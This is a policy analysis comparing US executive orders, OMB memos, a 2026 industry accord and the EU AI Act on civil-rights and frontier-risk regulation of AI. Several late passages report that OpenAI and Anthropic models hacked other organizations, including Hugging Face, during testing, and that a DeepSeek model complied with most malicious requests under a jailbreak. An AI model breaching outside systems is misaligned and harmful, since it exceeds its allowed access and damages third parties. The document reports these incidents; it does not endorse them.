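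Biden's order "didn't restrict free speech", as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, and it set no rules on what opinions a chatbot should express. Biden did tell agencies to advance equity and reduce disparate impacts, so conservatives who reject those aims were right that the order contained them, but the instructions applied to agencies' conduct rather than models' output. Trump's order on "woke AI" comes closer to what the attorneys general had feared, since it makes federal business conditional on a model's political slant. The aims of Biden's order were also less partisan than the platform implied. A Brookings fellow told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the "broad strokes" resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI, which had also called for systems that respect individual rights.

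### Did pairing the agendas make repeal easier?

There is some evidence that the civil-rights half of the order made the frontier-risk half more vulnerable. At a hearing, Cruz complained that NIST's guide to generative AI listed the "amplification" of historical biases as a risk, and he called the AI Safety Institute "radical", MeriTalk reported. In a later letter to a nonprofit, he described the institute's consortium as part of a plan for "policing speech" (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*). The institute's published tests were about hacking, biology and software, so it would have been harder to describe that way if its founding documents had not mentioned fairness.

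The frontier-risk provisions may also have weakened other parts of the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another witness at Mace's hearing, said that using the DPA "undermines some of the other important goals" in the order, meaning its goals for the government's own AI (House Oversight Committee).

The Senate Commerce Committee came close to testing whether the two agendas could be separated. Cruz first wanted to replace a bill establishing the AI Safety Institute with a ten-year moratorium on rules from both the order and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, according to Axios (2024). The committee passed the institute bill instead. But it accepted another of his amendments, which would bar agencies from telling developers to "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", as Transformer reported. The equity language was easier to defeat than the testing institute,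 even in a committee that Democrats controlled. Similarly, Ipsos polling in 2023 found that more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats supported standards and tests for safe AI, but Republicans were less keen on measures about AI in criminal justice and healthcare.

However, Trump could have revoked only section 7, on civil rights, and kept section 4, on safety and security. Beforehand, the Mercatus Center had thought it unclear whether he would repeal all or part of the order. A separate civil-rights order would not have survived, because he revoked the racial-equity orders the same day.

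Combining the two agendas probably lost the frontier-risk half some Republican goodwill, but it is unlikely to have determined whether the reporting requirement survived. The requirement had other opponents, including 20 attorneys general whose main argument would have been the same if the order had never mentioned discrimination. A separate frontier-risk order might still have lasted longer. Two other Biden orders that dealt with AI, on data centers and on cybersecurity, survived Trump's first day in office, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). But Biden had signed both only that month, neither had been a campaign target, and neither made AI developers report on their models.

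## What remains of each half?

The 2025 memo keeps most of the order's rules for the government's own AI, but it is shorter and does less about discrimination. The frontier-risk half's reporting requirement for companies ended in January 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration returned to some of the same dangers, asking companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to.

### What OMB kept

Trump told OMB to revise the 2024 memo. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is about a third shorter, and much of its text comes from the 2024 version.

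Agencies still have to name a Chief AI Officer, publish a use-case inventory and post a compliance plan. The largest agencies still need a governance board, which must include officials responsible for civil rights and civil liberties. The definition of AI has not changed, so a simple statistical model such as VA's CAN score still counts. Before an agency uses a risky system, it must test the system, write an impact assessment, and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. If the system does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

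OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The definition no longer includes harm to the climate or environment, which could make a system safety-impacting in 2024.

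OMB replaced the two lists of presumed uses with one list of 15 uses presumed to be high-impact. Friedler and Selbst note that OMB removed election systems and a wide range of education software, such as tools that detect cheating or predict a student's progress. An agency could still classify an education tool as high-impact, because the definition covers access to education, but it would have to decide that without a presumption from OMB.

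| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can decide that a presumed use does not count** | The Chief AI Officer | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| **Weighing the risks** | Benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | A named official signs to accept the risk |
| **Repeat testing** | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| **Discrimination** | Compare results across groups, look for stand-ins for protected traits, reduce harmful disparities | Describe any data on protected classes, and watch for effects that may violate civil-rights law |
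| **Telling people about adverse decisions** | Required | Not required |
| **Human review and appeals** | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| **Opting out** | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| **Trials exempt from the practices** | Tests before buying, and controlled tests | Pilots of "limited scale and duration" |
| **Systems that do not comply** | Stop using them | Stop using them |

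The pilot exemption is broader than the two exclusions it replaced, because a pilot can involve members of the public. OMB did not say how many people a "limited" pilot can include or how many months it can last. The Chief AI Officer has to certify each pilot, and the agency should apply the practices where it can.

The rules for waivers changed less. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, and the officer must still report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it annually. The agency must publish a summary.

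OMB also moved decisions down the hierarchy by telling agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. The official who accepts the risk of a fraud detector may therefore run the program that would use it. OMB encouraged this, reasoning that whoever is responsible for a program's results should also be responsible for its risks. That reasoning has some merit, but such an official also has the most to lose from a delay.

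In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the White House also recast the Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". This description emphasizes promoting AI, whereas under Biden the officers had to both promote and control it.

OMB replaced the purchasing memo on the same day with M-25-22. According to Friedler and Selbst, agencies' contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the minimum practices, so systems bought from vendors are still covered. OMB also told agencies to buy American AI where they can. It kept earlier advice to test vendors' products in real conditions and to stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

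### Does continuity outweigh change?

Friedler and Selbst call the degree of continuity between the Biden and Trump memos on government AI "surprising" and give structural reasons for it. Congress had required a memo of this kind. A government with hundreds of different AI systems also needs a document that turns general principles into instructions, whoever is president. And Biden had left in place the principles for government AI from Trump's 2020 order.

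The text supports them on several points. OMB still required agencies to have safeguards for civil rights and to mitigate "unlawful discrimination". It listed outputs that discriminate based on a protected characteristic as a source of risk, and "fairness" among the things that can go wrong.

Friedler and Selbst also present most of the evidence against their own reading. The words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared from the memo. In 2024, OMB told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination *or* harmful bias, or that decreased equity. In 2025, it told them only to "implement appropriate mitigations". Some of the cuts could be tidying, since merging two categories made many sentences redundant, but Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination.

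Limiting the concern to unlawful discrimination matters more because the administration defines unlawful discrimination narrowly. In his April 2025 order, Trump gave disparate-impact cases low priority and asserted that the doctrine itself "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law, but the officials who apply the memo work for Trump.

The CAN score assesses patients' risks, so OMB still presumes it to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about their care. Researchers suspected that the score missed some Black veterans at high risk of dying, though nobody had intended this. The 2024 memo's checks across groups could have found such a gap. The 2025 memo requires VA to watch for effects that may violate civil-rights law, but an official who accepts the president's view of disparate impact could decide that an unintended gap does not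 count. A careful department would still compare groups, which VA remains free to do.

The loss of notice weakens the appeals that OMB kept. Suppose an agency cuts off a woman's benefits after software flags her claim as fraudulent. Other laws may entitle her to a letter and a hearing. But if the letter does not mention the software, she will probably spend the hearing defending her honesty, when the better argument might be that the program confused her with someone else.

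Friedler and Selbst are right that the system of required practices survived. The new administration could have tried to reduce the minimum practices to recommendations, but it kept the duty to shut down systems that fail. Friedler and Selbst were comparing how much had changed between two documents, though, and for the civil-rights half it matters more which parts changed. OMB left the general safeguards largely alone and cut the ones written specifically to find discrimination and tell people about it.

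### The April 2026 deadline

OMB's April 2025 memo gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices. It rescinded the 2024 memo, whose deadline had already passed and whose extensions would have run out by December 2025. Systems with the longest extensions therefore gained about four months, and existing systems had no deadline in force for a year. The new memo offered no extensions, so an agency that was not ready in April 2026 had to issue a waiver, stop using the system, or decide that the system was not high-impact.

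Agencies' use of AI had meanwhile kept growing. VA's inventory listed 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*), 60% more than the 229 uses in OMB's file from January 2025. Some of the increase may come from better counting.

Reclassifying the system is the easiest of the three ways out, and two developments after the deadline concern classification. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service hiring policy, sent agencies a memo on AI in recruitment. OPM advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

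This is hard to reconcile with OMB's list, which names pre-employment screening and hiring. The likely explanation is that the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and OPM could say that a person still chooses whom to hire. DHS reasoned similarly about its border towers in 2024. OPM's view is sensible for a tool that checks whether an application is complete, but it would be much less so for one that ranks 500 applicants when the manager has time to read 30 files. A person would make the hire, but the software would have ruled out the other 470 applicants. OMB warned that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision.

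In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, found that the agency needed to set up an AI governance board and better classify its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The 2025 memo gave large agencies 90 days to convene such a board, so the SBA's was about fifteen months overdue.

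One agency's lapse shows that the classification problem of 2024 persisted under the new memo, though it is little evidence about other agencies. OMB may now be less able to notice the problem, because agencies have to send OMB their reasons for excluding a presumed use only if OMB asks. However, they must also publish a summary of each such decision.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On the frontier-risk side, the institute that tested models continued to operate after the order, which had required companies to report on their models, ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which were close to what it had already been testing. The department also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems.

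That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This was a form of bias testing, which the old institute's published tests had not included, but the results would not help anyone judge whether a model treats job applicants or patients fairly.

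### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He opened it by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. He then told officials to design a way for the government to see the most capable models early. It works in four steps:

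1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides. The decision depends on a classified test of how well the model can carry out cyber operations.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
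4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public, so the government might see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. Every step depends on the developer's consent. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

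Most of the rest concerns defense against hackers. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get access to defensive tools, including, where appropriate, the same covered frontier models that the government wants to inspect as a possible danger.

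The NSA's test replaces training compute with a measure of what a model can do. This is roughly what the Center for Data Innovation asked for in 2024, and it would cover a small model that turned out to be very good at hacking. However, it gives no warning of models that companies are still planning, and Trump did not ask for the training plans that Biden's order required.

The test also covers only cyber operations. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had also included biological weapons and escape from human control. CAISI still covered biosecurity, but Trump did not name it in the order. He assigned the framework to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. NIST, CAISI's parent body, only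 had to be consulted.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework and finished roughly on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete and that companies would meet the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details about its contents.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order and an accord that are easy to confuse. According to the White House, the order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton (2026) explains in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made the new term the federal government's preferred one in official documents and communications.

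The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", deals with safety. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board read the auditors' reports.

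The controls are supposed to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend), according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord also addresses models that hack into other systems, after OpenAI's models had breached the AI company Hugging Face. It therefore comes closer than the June order to addressing the third danger named in Biden's order, a model that escapes human control.

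Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The White House announced no way to enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The accord itself says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

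That is close to the Biden administration's position in 2023, when it called the companies' voluntary commitments a bridge to government action. Four of the seven companies in the first round that July (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed again in 2026. Biden ordered a mandatory reporting duty a little over three months after that first round. Trump's accord may not lead to mandatory rules soon, since on the day of the accord he promised to "never stifle" the technology. His vice president likewise presented working with AI companies as preferable to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

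### How the new arrangements compare with the 2023 duties

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | June 2026 framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Models** | Those above a compute threshold | Those the NSA designates after a cyber test | The signing companies' models |
| **What companies share** | Training plans, security measures, test results, large computing clusters | Access to the model itself | Evidence that their controls work |
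| **Who receives it** | Commerce Department | Federal government, then chosen partners | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's own board |
| **Main risks** | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication | Cyberattacks | Misaligned models, and models that hack other systems |
| **Power to block a release** | None | None | None |
| **Discrimination** | Not among the required test results | Not mentioned | Not among the reported steps |

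The June framework could go further than Biden's order in one respect, by giving officials access to models so they can run their own tests, including classified ones that a company could not design. Under the 2023 order, companies reported the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run. The AI Safety Institute obtained similar access to models in 2024, but only from companies that agreed to it, and the same condition applies now.

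The voluntary approach also avoids the dispute over the Defense Production Act, because a president who only makes a request can't be accused of stretching a statute. But the companies that most need watching may decline. Even two large developers that had signed the 2023 commitments, Amazon and Microsoft, were not among the accord's six signers.

None of the three arrangements lets officials stop a release, so Trump gave up no such power that Biden had. The government took its strongest step against particular models outside all three, when Commerce required Anthropic to get export licenses that same June. A developer deciding whether to join the framework would know that the government could impose such requirements, so joining may be less voluntary in practice than in law.

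The last row of the table has changed least. Trump's June order does not mention discrimination or civil rights, and the steps in the accord concern control of the models. The 2023 voluntary commitments, by contrast, listed bias and discrimination among the subjects for testing. That June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarized Trump's AI record and mentioned bias only in the political sense, citing his 2025 order against "ideological biases or social agendas" in the models that agencies use.

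### The order against state AI laws

As federal agencies did less about discriminatory software, state laws became more important, and in December 2025 Trump moved against those too. His order, printed in the Federal Register, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and singles out one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." He wrote that the ban might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

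An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used other kinds of pressure:

- **Lawsuits:** The Attorney General had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money:** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds, as far as the law allows. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
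- **Federal rules:** The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- **Legislation:** White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

The claim about false results has some merit. A score often cannot meet every standard of fairness at once, as the 2016 dispute over court risk scores showed. A law that demanded equal error rates could therefore push a developer to adjust scores that were accurate by another standard.

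But the fairer model is often also the more accurate one. A screening program based on rent payments would help the renter who had always paid on time but whose credit score was too low, and it would also help a landlord who wanted reliable tenants. A score that fails to identify sick Black veterans is inaccurate for them. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference made much the same argument in July 2025 against Trump's order on "woke AI".

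State versions of the frontier-risk half were also at risk. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. Trump had canceled the earlier federal reporting duty, but if the commission adopted such a standard, developers could again be required to report on their models to comply with federal rules.

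The order leaves states some room. The bill for Congress was not supposed to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI. A state could therefore require its own agencies to test benefits software for unequal results and tell people when the software contributes to a decision against them, as the 2024 memo had required of federal agencies. Trump listed no such exception for laws against discrimination by private companies.

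## How does the order compare with the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act also covers discrimination and severe dangers from powerful models, but it is a statute and binds private companies as well as public bodies. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages. A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, describes the Act's aims as promoting trustworthy AI and innovation while protecting "health, safety and fundamental rights".

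### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. Biden's order did not ban any private use of AI.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists eight areas where uses can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems*. The list overlaps heavily with OMB's 2024 lists for government AI, but it also covers private companies.

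Article 27 requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names public bodies, private providers of public services, and businesses such as banks and insurers. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do and who will oversee it. Unlike OMB's 2024 memo, Article 27 does not require them to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that the assessment is a minimum and that national authorities may examine systems more rigorously.

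Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", however they are used. Their developers must evaluate the models, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the Act's legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. EU lawmakers therefore covered civil rights and frontier risks in one set of model evaluations, whereas Biden did not include bias among the test results that companies had to report. In practice, the EU's emphasis is similar to the order's. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and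 harmful manipulation. They must examine discrimination only if they identify it as a further systemic risk.

### The EU also combined the agendas late

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI mainly by its intended use. General-purpose models do not fit that scheme easily because each has many uses. National governments started adding provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models to the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, according to European Sources Online.

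The US followed much the same sequence. It worked first on civil rights and particular uses of AI, then added duties for powerful models after ChatGPT's release. Biden signed his order less than six weeks before the EU reached its deal on the AI Act, so the two governments were settling their compute thresholds at almost the same time.

The processes differed more than the sequence. EU lawmakers spent over three years on a text that both Parliament and national governments had to accept. Biden's staff finished the order in months, and it needed only his signature. Commerce surveyed AI companies 88 days after he signed it. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information more than two years after the Act entered into force.

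### The main differences

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Presidential instruction, resting on existing statutes | Statute that applies directly in every member state |
| **Who is bound** | Federal agencies, developers of the largest models, owners of the largest clusters | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign companies |
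| **Trigger for models** | More than 10^26 operations, until Commerce chose another test | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| **Trigger for uses** | Government AI that affects rights or safety | Listed public and private uses, and AI in some regulated products |
| **Duties for model developers** | Report plans, security and test results | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
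| **Individual remedies** | No right to sue under the order; notice and some appeals under the 2024 memo | Complaint to a regulator; explanation of some decisions |
| **Penalties** | Possible civil or criminal penalties for not reporting; agencies must stop using AI that breaks the rules | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; up to 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
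| **Enforcer** | Commerce for company reports, OMB for agencies | The Commission's AI Office for models, mostly national authorities for uses |
| **How to undo it** | A new president's signature | A new law, agreed by Parliament and national governments |

The tenfold gap between the compute thresholds matters most for models just behind the frontier. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well below the American threshold but nearly four times the European one.

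The gap between the two thresholds mostly affects when the leading developers pass them. If their largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would pass the American threshold about 20 months after the European one. A smaller developer might pass only the European one.

A lower threshold also goes out of date sooner. The European Commission says its threshold is under review, and a recital of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for supplementing it with benchmarks of model capability. Crossing the EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

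### A hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads résumés and ranks applicants, and it shortlists 50% of men but only 35% of women.

Under Biden's order, the duties attached to an AI hiring tool depended on who used it. A private employer without federal contracts had no new duty, and a federal contractor had only the duties that older rules already imposed. A federal agency had to compare results for men and women and tell rejected applicants about the AI's role, or stop using the tool.

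Under the EU Act, the vendor must first check the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must then assign trained staff to supervise the system and tell applicants that it is in use. A public employer would also need an Article 27 assessment, but an ordinary private one would not.

The vendor could not easily avoid the high-risk category by saying that a person makes the final choice. In a worked example from the European Commission, software that matches candidates with vacancies is high-risk because its recommendations have "a direct bearing" on who gets referred to employers. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, adds that a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. The EU approach is stricter than the US personnel office's 2026 advice, under which AI that helps evaluate applicants probably needs no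 extra safeguards.

A rejected woman could complain to a regulator and ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision. Public bodies that enforce equality law could obtain the system's documentation through its regulator.

However, the high-risk duties do not start until 2 December 2027, and the EU exempted many older systems. If the vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool indefinitely without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Until the duties apply to the tool, the woman must rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data-protection law. A European applicant still has one advantage over an American one, because the EU has not told officials to give low priority to cases about unequal effects.

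### A frontier model under both systems

A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the compute thresholds in both Biden's order and the EU AI Act. Under the order, a company planning to train such a model had to report to the Commerce Department but could release the model whatever its tests showed.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model and reduce the risks it finds, which Biden never required. It can follow the Code of Practice to show that it complies; otherwise, according to a commercial guide to *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means". Signing the Code does not prove compliance, because the EU's 2026 amendment gives codes of practice only "limited legal effect".

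The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, but it does not license models before release. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

If the same company also built a hiring tool on its model, the AI Office would enforce both sets of rules against it. Biden's order had no equivalent, since Commerce collected the model reports but had no role in checking hiring software for bias.

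### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and depended on companies' cooperation until then. In 2026, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson replied that, once its enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

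The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during testing. The Commission was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in the year, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. But by 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Nemko points out that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

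In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the hacks. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on an exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the Commission loses, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model that escapes during testing can harm outsiders before its developer sells it.

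In Washington, the same hacks instead led six companies to sign a "morally binding" accord. The reporting duty in Biden's order would have been of limited help, because it did not specifically require companies to report incidents.

### Have the EU's rights duties slipped?

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its powers over models. The EU's amendment, known as the "digital omnibus", took effect six days earlier and postponed those duties and the Article 27 assessments by 16 months. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. Lawmakers did not change the start date for the systemic-risk duties.

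Their stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. That is plausible, since companies needed the standards to know how to comply and each country needed its own authorities. The rules for AI models, by contrast, applied to far fewer companies and had one central enforcer, and developers already had the Code to guide them.

The delay affects AI in critical infrastructure as well as rights. National Law Review warns against treating the omnibus as a general pause. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and two more took effect on 2 December 2026, against AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The omnibus also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for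 bias.

As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor US federal law requires an ordinary private employer to test its hiring AI for discrimination. The two differ sharply on frontier models and government AI. The EU's duties for model developers are in force, while Trump ended the US reporting requirement. US agencies must already apply safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. A European benefits office has until at least December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk rules, though data-protection law already limits what it can do.

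The motives also differ. Trump rejected disparate impact as a legal theory. EU lawmakers said they were not lowering the level of protection, and they set a new date, which they could postpone again.

### Rights or risk management?

Some legal scholars object to how both governments approached rights. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), law professor Margot Kaminski described American and European lawmakers converging on risk regulation, an approach in which organizations predict and reduce harms. Kaminski argued that it handles hard-to-measure harms poorly and gives affected people few ways to take part. Friedler and Selbst see OMB's 2025 memo as "a more explicit move to a risk regulation framework", partly because OMB merged rights and safety into one category.

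The difference matters when a system does well on average. Suppose a fraud detector saves an agency millions but wrongly cuts off payments to 200 families. An official weighing benefits against risks might accept that result, but each family would say it had a right to its payments regardless of the savings.

The EU's rules for vendors have a similar weakness. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that they serve mainly to let AI products circulate freely across the EU. The available legal power shaped the rules in both the EU and the US. Much of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and Biden's reporting requirements for AI models rested on a law about industrial readiness.

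The best defense of risk rules is that agencies can enforce them. A right against discrimination doesn't specify what an official must test, or when. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB's instructions had to be specific enough for OMB to check compliance, yet general enough to cover both detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Many people also never learn that software affected them, so they can't assert a right. US immigration officials tested their Hurricane Score for bias because a procedure required it, without a detainee having to sue.

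That reply is convincing about finding harm, but risk rules do little for the 200 families unless the families can also contest the decision. Risk rules also aren't always easier to put into effect. The EU's first bans, which work more like rights, started on time, while its duties for hiring tools had to wait for technical standards. OMB's 2024 memo combined the two approaches by requiring both tests and notice to the people harmed, but OMB dropped the notice requirement in 2025.
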